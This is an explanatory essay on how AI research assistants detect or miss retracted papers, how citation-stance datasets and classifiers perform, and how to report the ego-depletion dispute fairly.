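An assistant usually gives its model a few passages rather than a whole paper, so if the only retraction mark is in the title and the assistant passes along a paragraph from the results section, the mark does not reach the model. Tay tested several assistants on two papers from 2020 that journals later retracted. One was a widely criticised *Nature Communications* article on mentorship in science, and the other had attracted almost no discussion.

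Undermind, an assistant that writes research reports, warned about the obscure paper but not the famous mentorship article. Tay compared the reference lists and concluded that the warning depended on whether Undermind's record had "RETRACTED" in the title. Ai2 ScholarQA discussed the criticism and retraction of the mentorship article but summarised the obscure paper as sound. Tay suspects that the tool's information about the retraction came from papers that cited the article. This would fit Ai2's statement that the tool has no automatic check for retractions, and would explain why it used 17 of the magazine's 21 papers without a warning.

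Scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant both retrieved entries correctly marked as retracted, but used them in answers without a warning. A test that checked only for retraction labels in the search results would have passed both tools.

The model can also leave out a retraction that is plainly visible. Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page to Google's NotebookLM, ChatGPT running the o3 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for summaries. None warned him about the retraction. He blames the software that reads the PDF, but adds that the stamp often goes unnoticed "unless you explicitly ask". If a direct question gets the right answer, the software must have read the stamp, and the model left out the retraction because the request was only for a summary. Similarly, the larger models in the EU law test used labels almost perfectly when asked which text was current.

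These are single trials with models from 2025, and newer models may be better at warning users without being asked. But developers don't have to rely on that. Tay recommends that ordinary software, not the model, add the word "retracted" to the reference, and that the model also receive the retraction notice.

The other option is to leave retracted papers out. Scopus AI, from the publisher Elsevier, did this with the mentorship article, and Tay recommends it as the default for searches. Omitting them suits a student who wants an overview of a topic, but a student asking about a paper they already have needs to know that it was retracted. For uploaded files, Tay suggests that the software extract the DOI, look it up and warn the user even if the PDF has no retraction mark.

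### Checking the record in code

Code can check a paper's identifier against a retraction record, so the result doesn't depend on what the model remembers. ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for AI agents from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, includes a tool that does this, and its source code is public. The tool takes a DOI, requests the matching record from Crossref and confirms that the record has the same DOI. It then sorts the attached notices into retractions, expressions of concern and corrections, and returns a yes or no for each group with the details of every notice.

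If Crossref has no record of the DOI or doesn't respond, the tool returns an error instead of "not retracted". This is a good design, because NISO warns that people and machines may take a missing tag to mean there is no concern.

The tool still depends on the quality of Crossref's entries. Crossref allows 12 terms for the type of notice, but Tesseract Academy found 34 in use, including "retration" and "this_is_some_update_23". The tool recognises only exact terms, so if a paper's only notice were a "retration", it would list the notice but report the paper as not retracted. Such errors affect only 365 of about 476,000 records. A more common problem may be that the tool treats withdrawals as retractions whatever the reason, so it could report an outdated guideline as retracted.

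An agent also has to decide to call the tool. The code's description recommends calling it before citing a paper, but the tool can't enforce this.

PaperQA2, a system for answering questions from scientific papers, checks for retractions automatically. When it first indexes a folder of PDFs, it fetches data about each paper "with a retraction check", according to its documentation, Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2*. A catalogue entry, *PaperQA2 (FutureHouse)*, lists Retraction Watch, Crossref and Semantic Scholar among the system's sources.

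The retraction check can fail in two ways. A language model infers each paper's title and DOI from the PDF, and if it gets them wrong, the software may check the wrong paper. Users can prevent this by supplying a list of the correct DOIs. The second problem is that the documentation advises building the index once and reusing it for many questions. It describes updating the index for new files but not rechecking old ones, so if a journal later retracts an indexed paper, the index could fail to show the retraction until someone rebuilds it.

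Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* that PaperQA2 summarises each relevant passage and adds information about its source, such as the journal and citation count. The system could add a retraction mark in the same way, so that the model would see it with every passage from a retracted paper.

Checking the references again after the model has written its answer would probably be safest. An answer with ten references needs only ten lookups, and these would catch a retraction that happened after the assistant last updated its index.

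### Why a system that never checks scores 0.998

A benchmark could push developers to add such checks, but only if it can tell a careful system from a careless one. The score that Kargi Chauhan proposed in *Dead Science Walking* in June 2026, which falls when a system cites retracted papers without a warning, can't do this well on ordinary topics. Suppose a share *r* of the papers a system cites are retracted, and it warns about a share *w* of those. Its expected score is then:

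score = 1 − *r* × (1 − *w*)

If one paper in 500 is retracted, *r* is 0.002. A system that never warns has *w* = 0 and scores 0.998, while one that warns about every retracted paper scores 1.000. Chance can easily hide this 0.002 difference, since a system that never warns would get a perfect score on 82% of tests with 100 citations.

*Dead Science Walking* gives the same baseline of about 0.998 but says this "is not reassuring by itself". It recommends using the score on contested or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers are more common. That helps, but the other citations in an answer still raise the score. If every answer in the MIT Technology Review test had contained ten supporting citations, Consensus would have scored 0.91 despite using 18 of the 21 retracted papers.

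A test in which half the cited papers are retracted would spread the scores out. The table shows this for four imaginary systems.

| System's behaviour | Score with 0.2% retracted | Score with 50% retracted | Retracted papers with a warning | False alarms on intact papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| Warns about half of retracted papers | 0.999 | 0.75 | 50% | 0% |
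| Warns about every paper | 1.000 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Warns about retracted papers only | 1.000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

A system that warns about every paper still ties with a perfect one, because the formula doesn't count false alarms. A better test would pair each retracted paper with an unretracted one from the same journal, year and topic, and report warnings and false alarms separately for the papers the assistant finds. It should include obscure and recent retractions, papers with preprint copies, and expressions of concern, because the records tend to fail in these cases.

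With 200 retracted papers, the test could measure a warning rate to within about seven percentage points, but it would need many more intact papers to measure the false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms on 200 intact papers would only rule out a rate above about 1.5%, which is still far too high when retractions are so rare. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 intact papers. That is a lot of questions to ask a chatbot, but a developer could test the lookup software on that many in minutes.

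### Bad papers that no journal has retracted

Better retrieval could probably solve most of the problem for papers that journals have formally retracted. The data are free, OpenAlex marks nearly every retracted paper it holds, and Consensus cut its use of the 21 test papers by more than two-thirds in about two months. The remaining failures come mainly from old copies, poor matching and retraction marks that the software drops, all of which developers can fix without a better language model.

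But most unreliable findings never lead to a retraction. *Dead Science Walking* cites a project in which about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated, and another in which researchers could reproduce just 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, and these samples don't represent all of science. Still, the failure rates are hundreds of times higher than the share of papers that journals retract. A retraction check would find nothing for nearly all of these papers, so an assistant should report only that it found no retraction notice.

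An assistant can also search directly for evidence against a paper. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to compare the claims in 93 biology papers with the rest of the literature. It reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them. That leaves about 1.6 contradictions per paper, so finding one is weak evidence that a paper is unsound. The assistant would also have to judge which side has the better evidence and whether the disputed claim matters to the paper's conclusion.

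Lawyers have had a partial solution since 1873, when Frank Shepard began selling printed labels that listed the later cases citing a decision. Codes on the labels showed whether each later case had overruled, criticised or simply applied it. Tesseract Academy says that the company that now owns both Shepard's and Elsevier has connected Shepard's to a legal AI assistant. Scientific databases already record which papers cite which. To add codes like Shepard's, a person or program would have to read the citing passages and decide whether each one supports or disputes the cited work.

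## Citation-stance datasets: labelling whether a citing paper supports or disputes

Shepard's was also the model for the scientific citation index. In *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955), the American information scientist Eugene Garfield proposed a directory that would list, under each scientific article, every later article that cites it. He wanted to "eliminate the uncritical citation of fraudulent, incomplete, or obsolete data" by making criticism easy to find. He thought researchers couldn't reasonably be expected to search the literature for critics of every paper they use, but could be expected to check a list if one existed.

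Garfield tried the idea by hand on Hans Selye's well-known 1946 article on the body's response to stress. Of more than 500 later articles in one journal, 23 cited Selye. Garfield's sample entry uses a letter to mark each citing article as an original article, a review or an abstract. Unlike Shepard's, it has no code for whether the article agreed with Selye, so a scientist would have had to read all 23 to find a critic. Several of them listed Selye's paper in their references but never mentioned it in the text, so reading those would have been wasted effort.

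In the same article, Garfield suggested that the lists could also measure a paper's influence, and counting citations became by far the more common use. A citation that criticizes a paper still adds to its measured influence. Kunnath, Pride and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Semantic Classification of Citations*, give doubts about using plain citation counts to evaluate research as a key reason for classifying citations. This helps explain why some of the best-known datasets record whether a citing paper uses a method or only mentions it, but not whether it supports or disputes the cited paper.

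### How a citation becomes a labelled example

Suppose a paper says: "Lee (2015) found that the drug improves sleep. We saw no such effect in a larger sample." To turn this into a labelled example, researchers run software that finds the citation and extracts the text around it. They write a list of labels, such as "supports", "disputes" and "mentions", and ask people to choose one for the passage. Researchers can then use the labelled examples to train or test a model.

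The amount of text the software extracts can change the label. If a paper cites a source in one sentence and disputes it in the next, a careful reader who sees only the first sentence would label the citation a mention. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) notes that the two benchmarks it uses, ACL-ARC and SciCite, give one label to one sentence, although earlier research found that real citations often extend over several sentences and serve several purposes.

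Labels may come from specialists or paid crowd workers. Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, used 850 crowd workers to label most of SciCite. They excluded workers who scored below 75% on test questions that an expert had already answered. Each sentence received 3.74 labels on average, with more weight given to workers who had scored well on the test questions. The researchers discarded sentences on which the workers agreed too little. An expert relabelled 100 of the remaining sentences and agreed with the crowd on 86%. A trained expert also labelled a separate set of 1,861 sentences for testing models.

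Discarding sentences that annotators label differently makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes a lot of indirect criticism from the training examples, since annotators are most likely to disagree about it.

Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, measured how well people agree on a question closer to stance. Seven researchers judged over 3,000 citing sentences, two to a sentence, and decided whether each expressed a scientific disagreement. They saw only the sentence, without the paper's title, authors or field. The two coders gave the same answer 85.5% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so Lamers and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

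kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' kappa was 0.66, meaning they achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over the agreement expected by chance, which was about 57%. They agreed on 96% of sentences containing "no consensus" or a similar phrase, but on 64% of those containing "questionable". A model that disagrees with one in seven labels on such a task may be no worse than a second human reader.

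### Two popular datasets have no label for disagreement

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Separates dispute from support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athar's corpus (2011) | Several thousand citing sentences | Positive, negative, neutral | Partly |
| ACL-ARC (2018) | 1,941 citations from 186 papers | Background, uses, compares or contrasts, motivation, extends, future work | No |
| SciCite (2019) | 11,020 citations from 6,627 papers | Background, method, result comparison | No |
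| scite (2021) | Over 880 million citation statements | Supporting, contrasting, mentioning | Yes |

Awais Athar's corpus, drawn from computational linguistics papers, labels citations by sentiment, meaning whether the citing author sounds favourable or critical. Sentiment overlaps only partly with stance. For example, "Lee's method is elegant but slow" criticises a method without disputing a finding. Someone labelling tone could reasonably mark "Contrary to Lee, we found no effect" as neutral, even though it disputes Lee's finding.

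David Jurgens and colleagues built ACL-ARC, also from computational linguistics papers, and had specialists in the field label it. Cohan and colleagues report that 51% of its citations are background and 18% are comparisons. Comparing and contrasting share one label, so "our results match Lee's" and "our results contradict Lee's" get the same label.

SciCite also puts support and dispute under one label. Its "result comparison" label, which applies to 13% of citations, covers any comparison of a paper's findings with those of other work. Both examples that Cohan and colleagues give for this label report agreement with earlier studies, but a sentence reporting disagreement would also fit the definition. They chose only three labels because finer categories are often too rare to be useful in large-scale analysis, and they treated motivation, extension and future work as background. That was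 sensible for their purpose, but the dataset can't show whether a model recognises disputes.

In 2020 David Pride and Petr Knoth tried to fill the gap by dividing ACL-ARC's comparison label into similarities, differences and disagreement. The omission also affects tools that readers use. Semantic Scholar, a large free search engine for papers, labelled citations as background, method or results, with no label for disagreement. This was as of March 2022, when Tay compared several services in *Web of Science and Scholarcy adds citation context features with a twist*.

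Scite, a commercial index, is the only one of the four in the table designed to show readers whether later work supports or contradicts a paper. Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021), who were employees, consultants or shareholders of the company, describe how it extracts citation statements from more than 25 million full-text articles and labels each statement with a deep-learning model. Because the 880 million labels are a model's predictions, they can't replace human labels for testing another model.

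Scite renamed its "disputing" category "contrasting", which is more cautious and probably more accurate. If one trial finds that a drug works in adults and a later trial finds no effect in children, the results contrast, but the later trial doesn't dispute the earlier one.

### How well models classify citations

Tests usually report an F1 score for each label. It combines precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

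F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It can still hide a model's complete failure on one label. A model that classified every supporting and mentioning citation correctly but never found a dispute would have a macro-F1 of about 0.67, higher than either prompted model in the table below scored on ACL-ARC.

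Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, tested twelve open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, varying the instructions, the number of worked examples and the question format. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B did best. Asking it to choose from a list of labels helped a lot, and this format appeared in 93% of the top 5% of configurations on SciCite. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on labelled citations.

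In November 2026 Bezerra and Amancio reported a similar comparison. They tested eight open-weight models of 8 to 20 billion parameters against SciBERT and SPECTER, two much smaller models for scientific text, which they fine-tuned on the same datasets.

| Study and method | ACL-ARC | SciCite |
|---|---|---|
| Koloveas and colleagues, best prompted model | 0.61–0.65 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Koloveas and colleagues, same model fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.87 |
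| Bezerra and Amancio, best prompted model | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Bezerra and Amancio, best fine-tuned small model | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The two studies used somewhat different test sentences, so small differences between their results mean little. Fine-tuning beat prompting in both. Bezerra and Amancio also cite CiteFusion, a combination of fine-tuned models that scored 0.76 on ACL-ARC and 0.90 on SciCite. Models that reasoned before answering were no more accurate than the others and took 22 to 653 times as long as the fastest model.

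None of these averages measures how well models detect disputes, because neither dataset labels them. The closest evidence is how models handle ACL-ARC's comparison label, where any disputes about results would most likely be. Bezerra and Amancio's best prompted model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, labelled 43 of 80 comparisons as background, so it recognised at most 37 of them (46%). The 80 cases come from only about 20 sentences, each tested under four prompt settings, so the percentage is very uncertain. This kind of error is still worrying for anyone looking for critics, because a comparison labelled as background is lost among the many citations that carry no judgment.

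In the same study, when Bezerra and Amancio replaced the citing sentence with the abstracts of both papers, gpt-oss-20b's score fell to between 0.20 and 0.26 on ACL-ARC and to about 0.42 on SciCite. It scored even lower with author names alone. An assistant that has only the abstracts of later papers therefore can't reliably work out why they cite the earlier one. It needs the full text, which for many papers is behind a paywall.

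These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current models may do considerably better. But their results would still depend on labels that people disagree about, and a higher average score on SciCite or ACL-ARC wouldn't show how many disputes they miss.

Scite has a label for contrasting citations, which three librarians checked in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown, 2023). They started with 324 citations from systematic reviews that had cited retracted papers. Scite had classified 98 of them, and the librarians read and classified the same 98 themselves.

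| Label | Scite | Librarians |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

Scite found none of the 17 contrasting citations. Even allowing for chance, its true recall on such citations is unlikely to be above about 20%. The librarians' F1 scores, which ranged from 0.0 to 0.58, suggest that scite correctly labelled all 39 mentions and also labelled nearly everything else as a mention.

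This is one small, unusual sample. Systematic reviews often describe studies in dry, compressed language, and scite may have improved its model since. But the sample is highly relevant to scholarly standing because every cited paper in it was retracted, either before or after it was cited. A reader checking scite's labels for these citations would have seen no sign of disagreement.

### Why most flagged disputes can be wrong

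Disputes are rare, which causes the same difficulty as the rarity of retractions. Lamers and colleagues searched 145 million citing sentences from Elsevier journals for phrases such as "no consensus", "controversy" and "contradict". The 23 search patterns that their coders had found at least 80% valid matched 0.31% of the sentences.

Take 10,000 citations, of which 0.3%, or 30, dispute the cited work. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the other citations. It finds 24 of the 30 disputes and adds about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,970). Its precision is:

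24 ÷ (24 + 100) ≈ 19%

The classifier labels almost 99% of all citations correctly, but about four in five of its warnings are wrong. To reach 80% precision with the same recall, it could raise only six false alarms in 9,970 citations, or about 0.06%.

The result depends heavily on how common disputes are, which nobody knows very well. The 0.31% figure from Lamers and colleagues misses some disputes, because they deliberately left out phrases that often matched other things, but it also counts sentences that report a controversy in the field without disputing the cited paper. They mention two higher estimates, 0.8% for scite's "disputing" citations and 2.4% for negative references in an immunology journal. The table applies the same imaginary classifier to each rate.

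| Source of the rate | Disputing share | Disputes found per 10,000 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamers and colleagues, mathematics and computer science | 0.06% | 5 of 6 | 100 | 5% |
| Lamers and colleagues, all fields (rounded) | 0.3% | 24 of 30 | 100 | 19% |
| Lamers and colleagues, social sciences and humanities | 0.61% | 49 of 61 | 99 | 33% |
| Scite | 0.8% | 64 of 80 | 99 | 39% |
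| Immunology journal | 2.4% | 192 of 240 | 98 | 66% |

A "disputing" label is therefore much more trustworthy in sociology than in mathematics. The assumed 1% false-alarm rate may also be too low. In Bezerra and Amancio's test, gpt-oss-20b mislabelled 16 of 164 background citations, although only some of those errors would have looked like disputes.

False alarms also accumulate as a paper gathers citations. With this classifier, a paper that nobody has disputed would show about five disputes after 500 citations and about 50 after 5,000. Comparing raw counts would therefore make the most cited papers look the most doubtful.

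### Why a tally of stances is not a verdict

In a 2021 review of scite for the *Journal of the Medical Library Association*, Stacy Brody imagined a student about to cite a paper because many others have cited it. The student sees many contrasting statements and may choose a less disputed paper instead. This is better than relying on the citation count, but the student could still be rejecting the sounder paper.

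Even perfect labels wouldn't solve this. In their sample of citations to retracted papers, the librarians read carefully and labelled 42 citations as supporting and 17 as contrasting, so 71% of those that took a side were supportive. Some of the reviews may have appeared before the retractions, and a journal can retract a paper whose findings are true. But a student who judged the papers by this tally would have concluded that they were in fairly good standing.

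One reason is that criticism is often polite. An author might write that an earlier estimate "may not generalise" when everyone in the field understands this to mean that it is wrong. Lamers and colleagues count two papers as disagreeing if they rest on incompatible assumptions, even if neither explicitly contradicts the other. Authors may also have reasons to criticise some people's work more gently, including their own. Lamers and colleagues found disagreement 2.4 times as often in citations of other people's work as in self-citations. And specialists who no longer believe a result may simply stop citing it, so there is no citation to label.

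A citation labelled as a dispute may concern only one of the cited paper's claims, or none of them. Lamers and colleagues looked at the papers that attracted the most disagreement citations in their data. One was a 2009 paper on brain imaging that researchers had welcomed as an improvement in method, and that later authors often cited to draw a contrast with other methods. Another was a review of "lipid rafts", structures that may or may not exist in cell membranes. Authors cited the review as evidence that a controversy existed, not to object to it. Even a real objection may be to a secondary analysis in a paper whose main result nobody doubts, and a label attached to the whole paper doesn't show which claim is disputed.

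Citing authors can also misdescribe a source. Suppose Lee found that a drug helps people fall asleep sooner, and a later paper says, "Contrary to Lee, we found that the drug does not cure insomnia." The classifier would be right to label this sentence as a dispute, but Lee never claimed a cure, and the two findings are compatible. A person or model would have to read Lee's paper to notice this.

Finally, critics can be wrong, even when they are the majority. Many of the most disputed papers that Lamers and colleagues found belong to one long argument among geologists about how a block of ancient crust in northern China formed. In such an argument, each side adds to the other's count of disputes, and the side that publishes more papers adds more. Lamers and colleagues also recall that scientists at first rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move. A stance index from the 1920s would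 have shown many disputes over Wegener's work, and a reader who relied on that count would have wrongly concluded that continents don't move.

### The case for scite

Scite's defenders can fairly answer that readers don't have to trust its tally, because they can check the labels themselves. Nicholson and colleagues stress that scite shows the text around each citation along with the label. A reader can open the contrasting citations, see what the critics wrote and dismiss each mistake in a few seconds. Ordinary citation indexes don't distinguish support from contradiction, so it is fair to compare scite with a bare count, and even an imperfect label adds information to that.

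In the precision example, someone looking for the 30 disputes could read the roughly 124 passages the classifier flags, instead of all 10,000, and would find 24 of the disputes. A precision of 19% is very poor for a verdict but very good for a reading list, since it is more than 60 times the rate of disputes in the unsorted passages. This is close to Garfield's aim of making a check practicable for a conscientious scholar. According to Tay's comparison, Scite also detects retracted papers separately, so it doesn't depend on citation labels to warn about them.

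I find this defence convincing for the disputes that scite flags, because a reader can correct a false alarm by reading the passage. It doesn't cover the disputes that scite misses, because the reader has no flagged passage to check. The librarians' test suggests that misses are the larger problem, at least in systematic reviews. Scite had also classified only 98 of the 324 citations in their original sample, so a disputing paper could be absent from the index altogether. A count of zero contrasting citations should therefore change a reader's opinion of a paper very little.

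An assistant could use the labels in the same way, by retrieving and reading the flagged passages, then describing the objections instead of reporting the numbers. Elicit had a similar feature by 2022. Tay's comparison lists it as "Possible critiques" and describes it as using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to look for criticisms of a paper.

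## Ego depletion: reporting a disputed finding and the replies to it

An assistant that has found a paper's critics still has to describe the argument fairly, which can be hard. One example is ego depletion, the theory in social psychology that self-control draws on a limited resource, so a person who has just resisted a temptation has less of it left for the next task. Psychologists have argued about the theory for more than a decade, both sides have published replies, and the evidence shifted again in October 2025. No journal has retracted the founding work.

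### A popular effect of medium size

Roy Baumeister and colleagues published their first experiments on ego depletion in 1998. In the best-known experiment, they let some hungry students eat chocolate and told others to eat only radishes. The radish group then gave up sooner on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution.

Most later experiments used the same two steps, as Carter and McCullough (2014) explain in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*. One group does a task that demands self-control, while a control group does an easier version. Both groups then do a different task that also needs self-control. Researchers usually report the difference on this second task as Cohen's d:

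d = (control group's mean − depleted group's mean) ÷ standard deviation

Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 83 studies in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010). Across 198 tests, they found an average effect size (d) of 0.62, meaning the average depleted person did worse than about 73% of the control group. Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that his laboratory had struggled to reproduce the effect. Because so many other laboratories had succeeded, he and a colleague turned to a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

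Unpublished failures could have inflated the average effect. Hagger's team calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero to cancel the result. But if journals mostly publish positive results, the unpublished experiments will average less than zero, and far fewer of them would be needed. Carter and McCullough point out that statisticians have widely criticised this type of calculation.

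### The critique of 2014

Carter and McCullough had also failed to produce the effect, and they reanalysed Hagger's data to find out why. Of the 198 tests, 151 were statistically significant. Given the studies' sizes, only about 109 to 125 should have been significant even if the effect was real. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

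One way to correct for this is to fit a line through the results and extend it to an imaginary study with no sampling error:

d = −0.10 + 2.72 × standard error

A study with 25 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.28, so the line predicts a d of about 0.67. With 200 people in each group, the prediction falls to 0.17. At a standard error of zero, the predicted d is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

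Other corrections gave quite different answers:

| Method | Estimated d |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.62 |
| Trim and fill, which adds the studies that seem to be missing | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| PEESE, which uses the squared standard error | 0.25 |
| PET, the line described above | −0.10 |

Carter and McCullough preferred PET because they followed an existing rule that PEESE should be used only when PET finds an effect different from zero. They supported the rule with a study of antidepressants that also had results from unpublished trials. The published trials gave an effect of 0.41, and the full set gave 0.31. Under the rule, PEESE was the method to use, and it gave 0.29 from the published trials alone. But PET gave 0.19, so it can understate a real effect. The critique is therefore much stronger evidence that 0.62 was too high than that the true effect is zero.

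Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014) answered an earlier version of this analysis in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as "Too Incredible"*. They reject the conclusion in their title, but according to Carter and McCullough, they also independently reproduced the critics' numbers.

Defenders objected more strongly to a later meta-analysis that included unpublished work. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* argues that the critics discarded most of the relevant published studies and relied heavily on unpublished ones from a small group of researchers. Even so, the critics' broadest sample gave an effect of 0.43 before correction. The complaint is reasonable, but using only published studies creates the opposite bias.

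### Twenty-three laboratories and an untested task

Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance. They reported it in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). According to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people. The organisers considered the original tasks too elaborate for so many laboratories, so they used a computerised procedure from a 2014 study by Chandra Sripada and colleagues. The effect size was 0.04.

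According to the Association for Psychological Science, the organisers said the result raised "considerable doubts" because the procedure closely matched the standard two-task design. Sripada and colleagues accepted that their own finding had not replicated, but warned against applying the result to ego depletion in general because the tasks used to study it vary so much.

Baumeister and Vohs (2016) replied in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications* that the replication had not tested the theory. In the usual paper version of the task, people first get into the habit of crossing out every letter "e", then have to resist the habit when the rules change. In the replication's computerised version, participants only pressed a button to show whether a word contained an "e" that was not next to another vowel. Baumeister and Vohs argue that without a habit to resist, the task was difficult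 but required no self-control. Participants reported feeling frustrated but not tired, which is unusual in these studies.

Dang (2016) similarly argues that the original task had three demanding features and that the replication kept only one, the more complex rules. The commentary has the same title as the replication report, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*.

This is a serious reply, but Baumeister had himself passed the Sripada procedure on to the organisers, and he and Vohs did not object to it. They explain that the organisers had rejected every procedure Baumeister suggested, because the tasks had to be computerised and independent of language and culture. They say that their approval meant "Sure, go ahead", and that they had expected the effect to be strong enough to appear even with a weak method.

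The reply could also make the theory very hard to refute. If defenders can attribute every null result to a first task that failed to deplete anyone, no null result can count against the theory. They need an independent sign that depletion took place, and Baumeister and Vohs admit that people usually can't report it, though they consider self-reported fatigue the closest to a reliable measure. They also cite Dang's finding that people in the depletion group who reported more fatigue did worse on the second task. That is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign fatigue at random, and people who are bad at such tasks may find them more tiring.

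Baumeister and Vohs nevertheless conceded that the failure "shifts the burden of proof" onto those who believe in the effect. They promised a new multi-site study with well-tested procedures.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) replied to their critics in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*. They begin with their own estimate of 0.62, then give the critics' corrected estimate near zero. An assistant could reasonably introduce the dispute the same way.

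### Three small effects and a larger one

Vohs kept the promise with *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people using tasks that specialists in ego depletion had proposed. Its coauthors included Hagger and the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, now a critic of the theory. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* reports another group's replication across 12 laboratories.

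Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, then tried a much longer first task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a signal that naturally draws the eye. They then did a Go/No-go task, in which people respond to some signals and hold back on others.

| Study | Sites | People tested | First task | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
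| 2016 replication | 23 laboratories | 2,141 | Computerised letter task | 0.04 |
| Twelve-laboratory replication | 12 laboratories | 1,775 | Stroop task (naming ink colours while ignoring the words) | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 laboratories | 3,531 | Crossing out letters, or writing without "a" and "n" | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues (2025) | 14 samples | 2,078 | Antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 |

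The first three results are all close to zero. Their average, weighted by the number of people analysed, is about 0.06, a tenth of the 2010 estimate, but it is rough because the tasks differed. The 2025 effect is about half the 2010 estimate, and it hardly varied between samples.

Vohs and colleagues also give some evidence about whether their first tasks were demanding enough. Participants who wrote a story without the letters "a" and "n" rated the task as far more effortful than the control group rated ordinary writing (d = 3.09), but the two groups' later performance was almost identical (d = 0.01). The letter-crossing task produced a much smaller difference in effort (d = 0.46) and a slightly larger effect on later performance (d = 0.12). So high effort alone did not produce depletion. But the difference in reported fatigue across both tasks was small (d = 0.24), so these results don't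 rule out the defenders' argument that people have to become tired.

The analysis they had committed to in advance excluded 30% of participants, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. The resulting effect of 0.06 was not statistically significant. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and significant. They also found the data 4.4 times more likely if the effect was zero than if it was somewhere around 0.30. That is evidence against a moderate effect, but a very small one would fit the data well.

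In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Englert and Bertrams (2021) reject the study as evidence for either side. Baumeister appears to describe the same study in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay written after the 2025 result. He says its results were perfectly mixed and that the editor told the authors to "bury the successful replication in a supplementary online file". But the published abstract gives the significant result, and only the details are in the supplement. The authors had also committed in advance to the analysis with exclusions, which is a good reason to report that analysis first. An assistant that repeated Baumeister's account without opening the article would mislead its user.

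Baumeister now counts two complete and two partial successes among the multi-laboratory studies, and thinks ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in social psychology. He argues that luck would have produced as many significant results against the effect as for it, whereas there are hundreds for it and almost none against. This argument would be strong if researchers and journals treated both directions alike, but results that support a popular theory are easier to publish. Carter and McCullough cite a simulation in which the true effect was zero. Selective publication alone produced an average effect of 0.35, and adding flexible data analysis raised it to 0.48.

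In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht accepts the 2025 result as "about as convincing as results get in psychology". (He discloses that he has worked with Dang.) But he thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The original theory claimed that a few minutes of self-control could deplete a special resource, and he sees nothing in the new study that supports that claim or the many experiments that relied on brief tasks.

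The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Baumeister now calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue", and both he and Inzlicht cite evidence that medical workers wash their hands less as a shift goes on. They still disagree about whether the older experiments have any value as evidence. Inzlicht has the better case here, because the large studies with brief tasks found so little.

Sample size is another reason to distrust the older experiments. Inzlicht estimates that a study would need about 320 participants to have a good chance of detecting the 2025 effect. By the same standard calculation, a study would need almost 9,000 to detect an effect of 0.06.

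### A checklist for a fair report

A fair report on a disputed finding needs at least five things:

1. **The original claim**, as its authors made it. Baumeister's group claimed that self-control declines with use and that a limited resource explains the decline. The 2025 study supports the first part under demanding conditions, but it doesn't show that the resource exists.
2. **The strongest criticism**, with its evidence. "Some researchers have questions" gives the user nothing to evaluate. The failed replications are much stronger evidence than any complaint about how vague the resource is.
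3. **The authors' answer**, including what they concede. Baumeister and Vohs objected to the task, but they also accepted the burden of proof.
4. **The present weight of evidence**, with dates and effect sizes. An account that stops in 2016 leaves out most of the large studies.
5. **What remains open.** Independent groups still need to repeat the 2025 result, and researchers disagree about whether tired people become less able to control themselves or just less willing.

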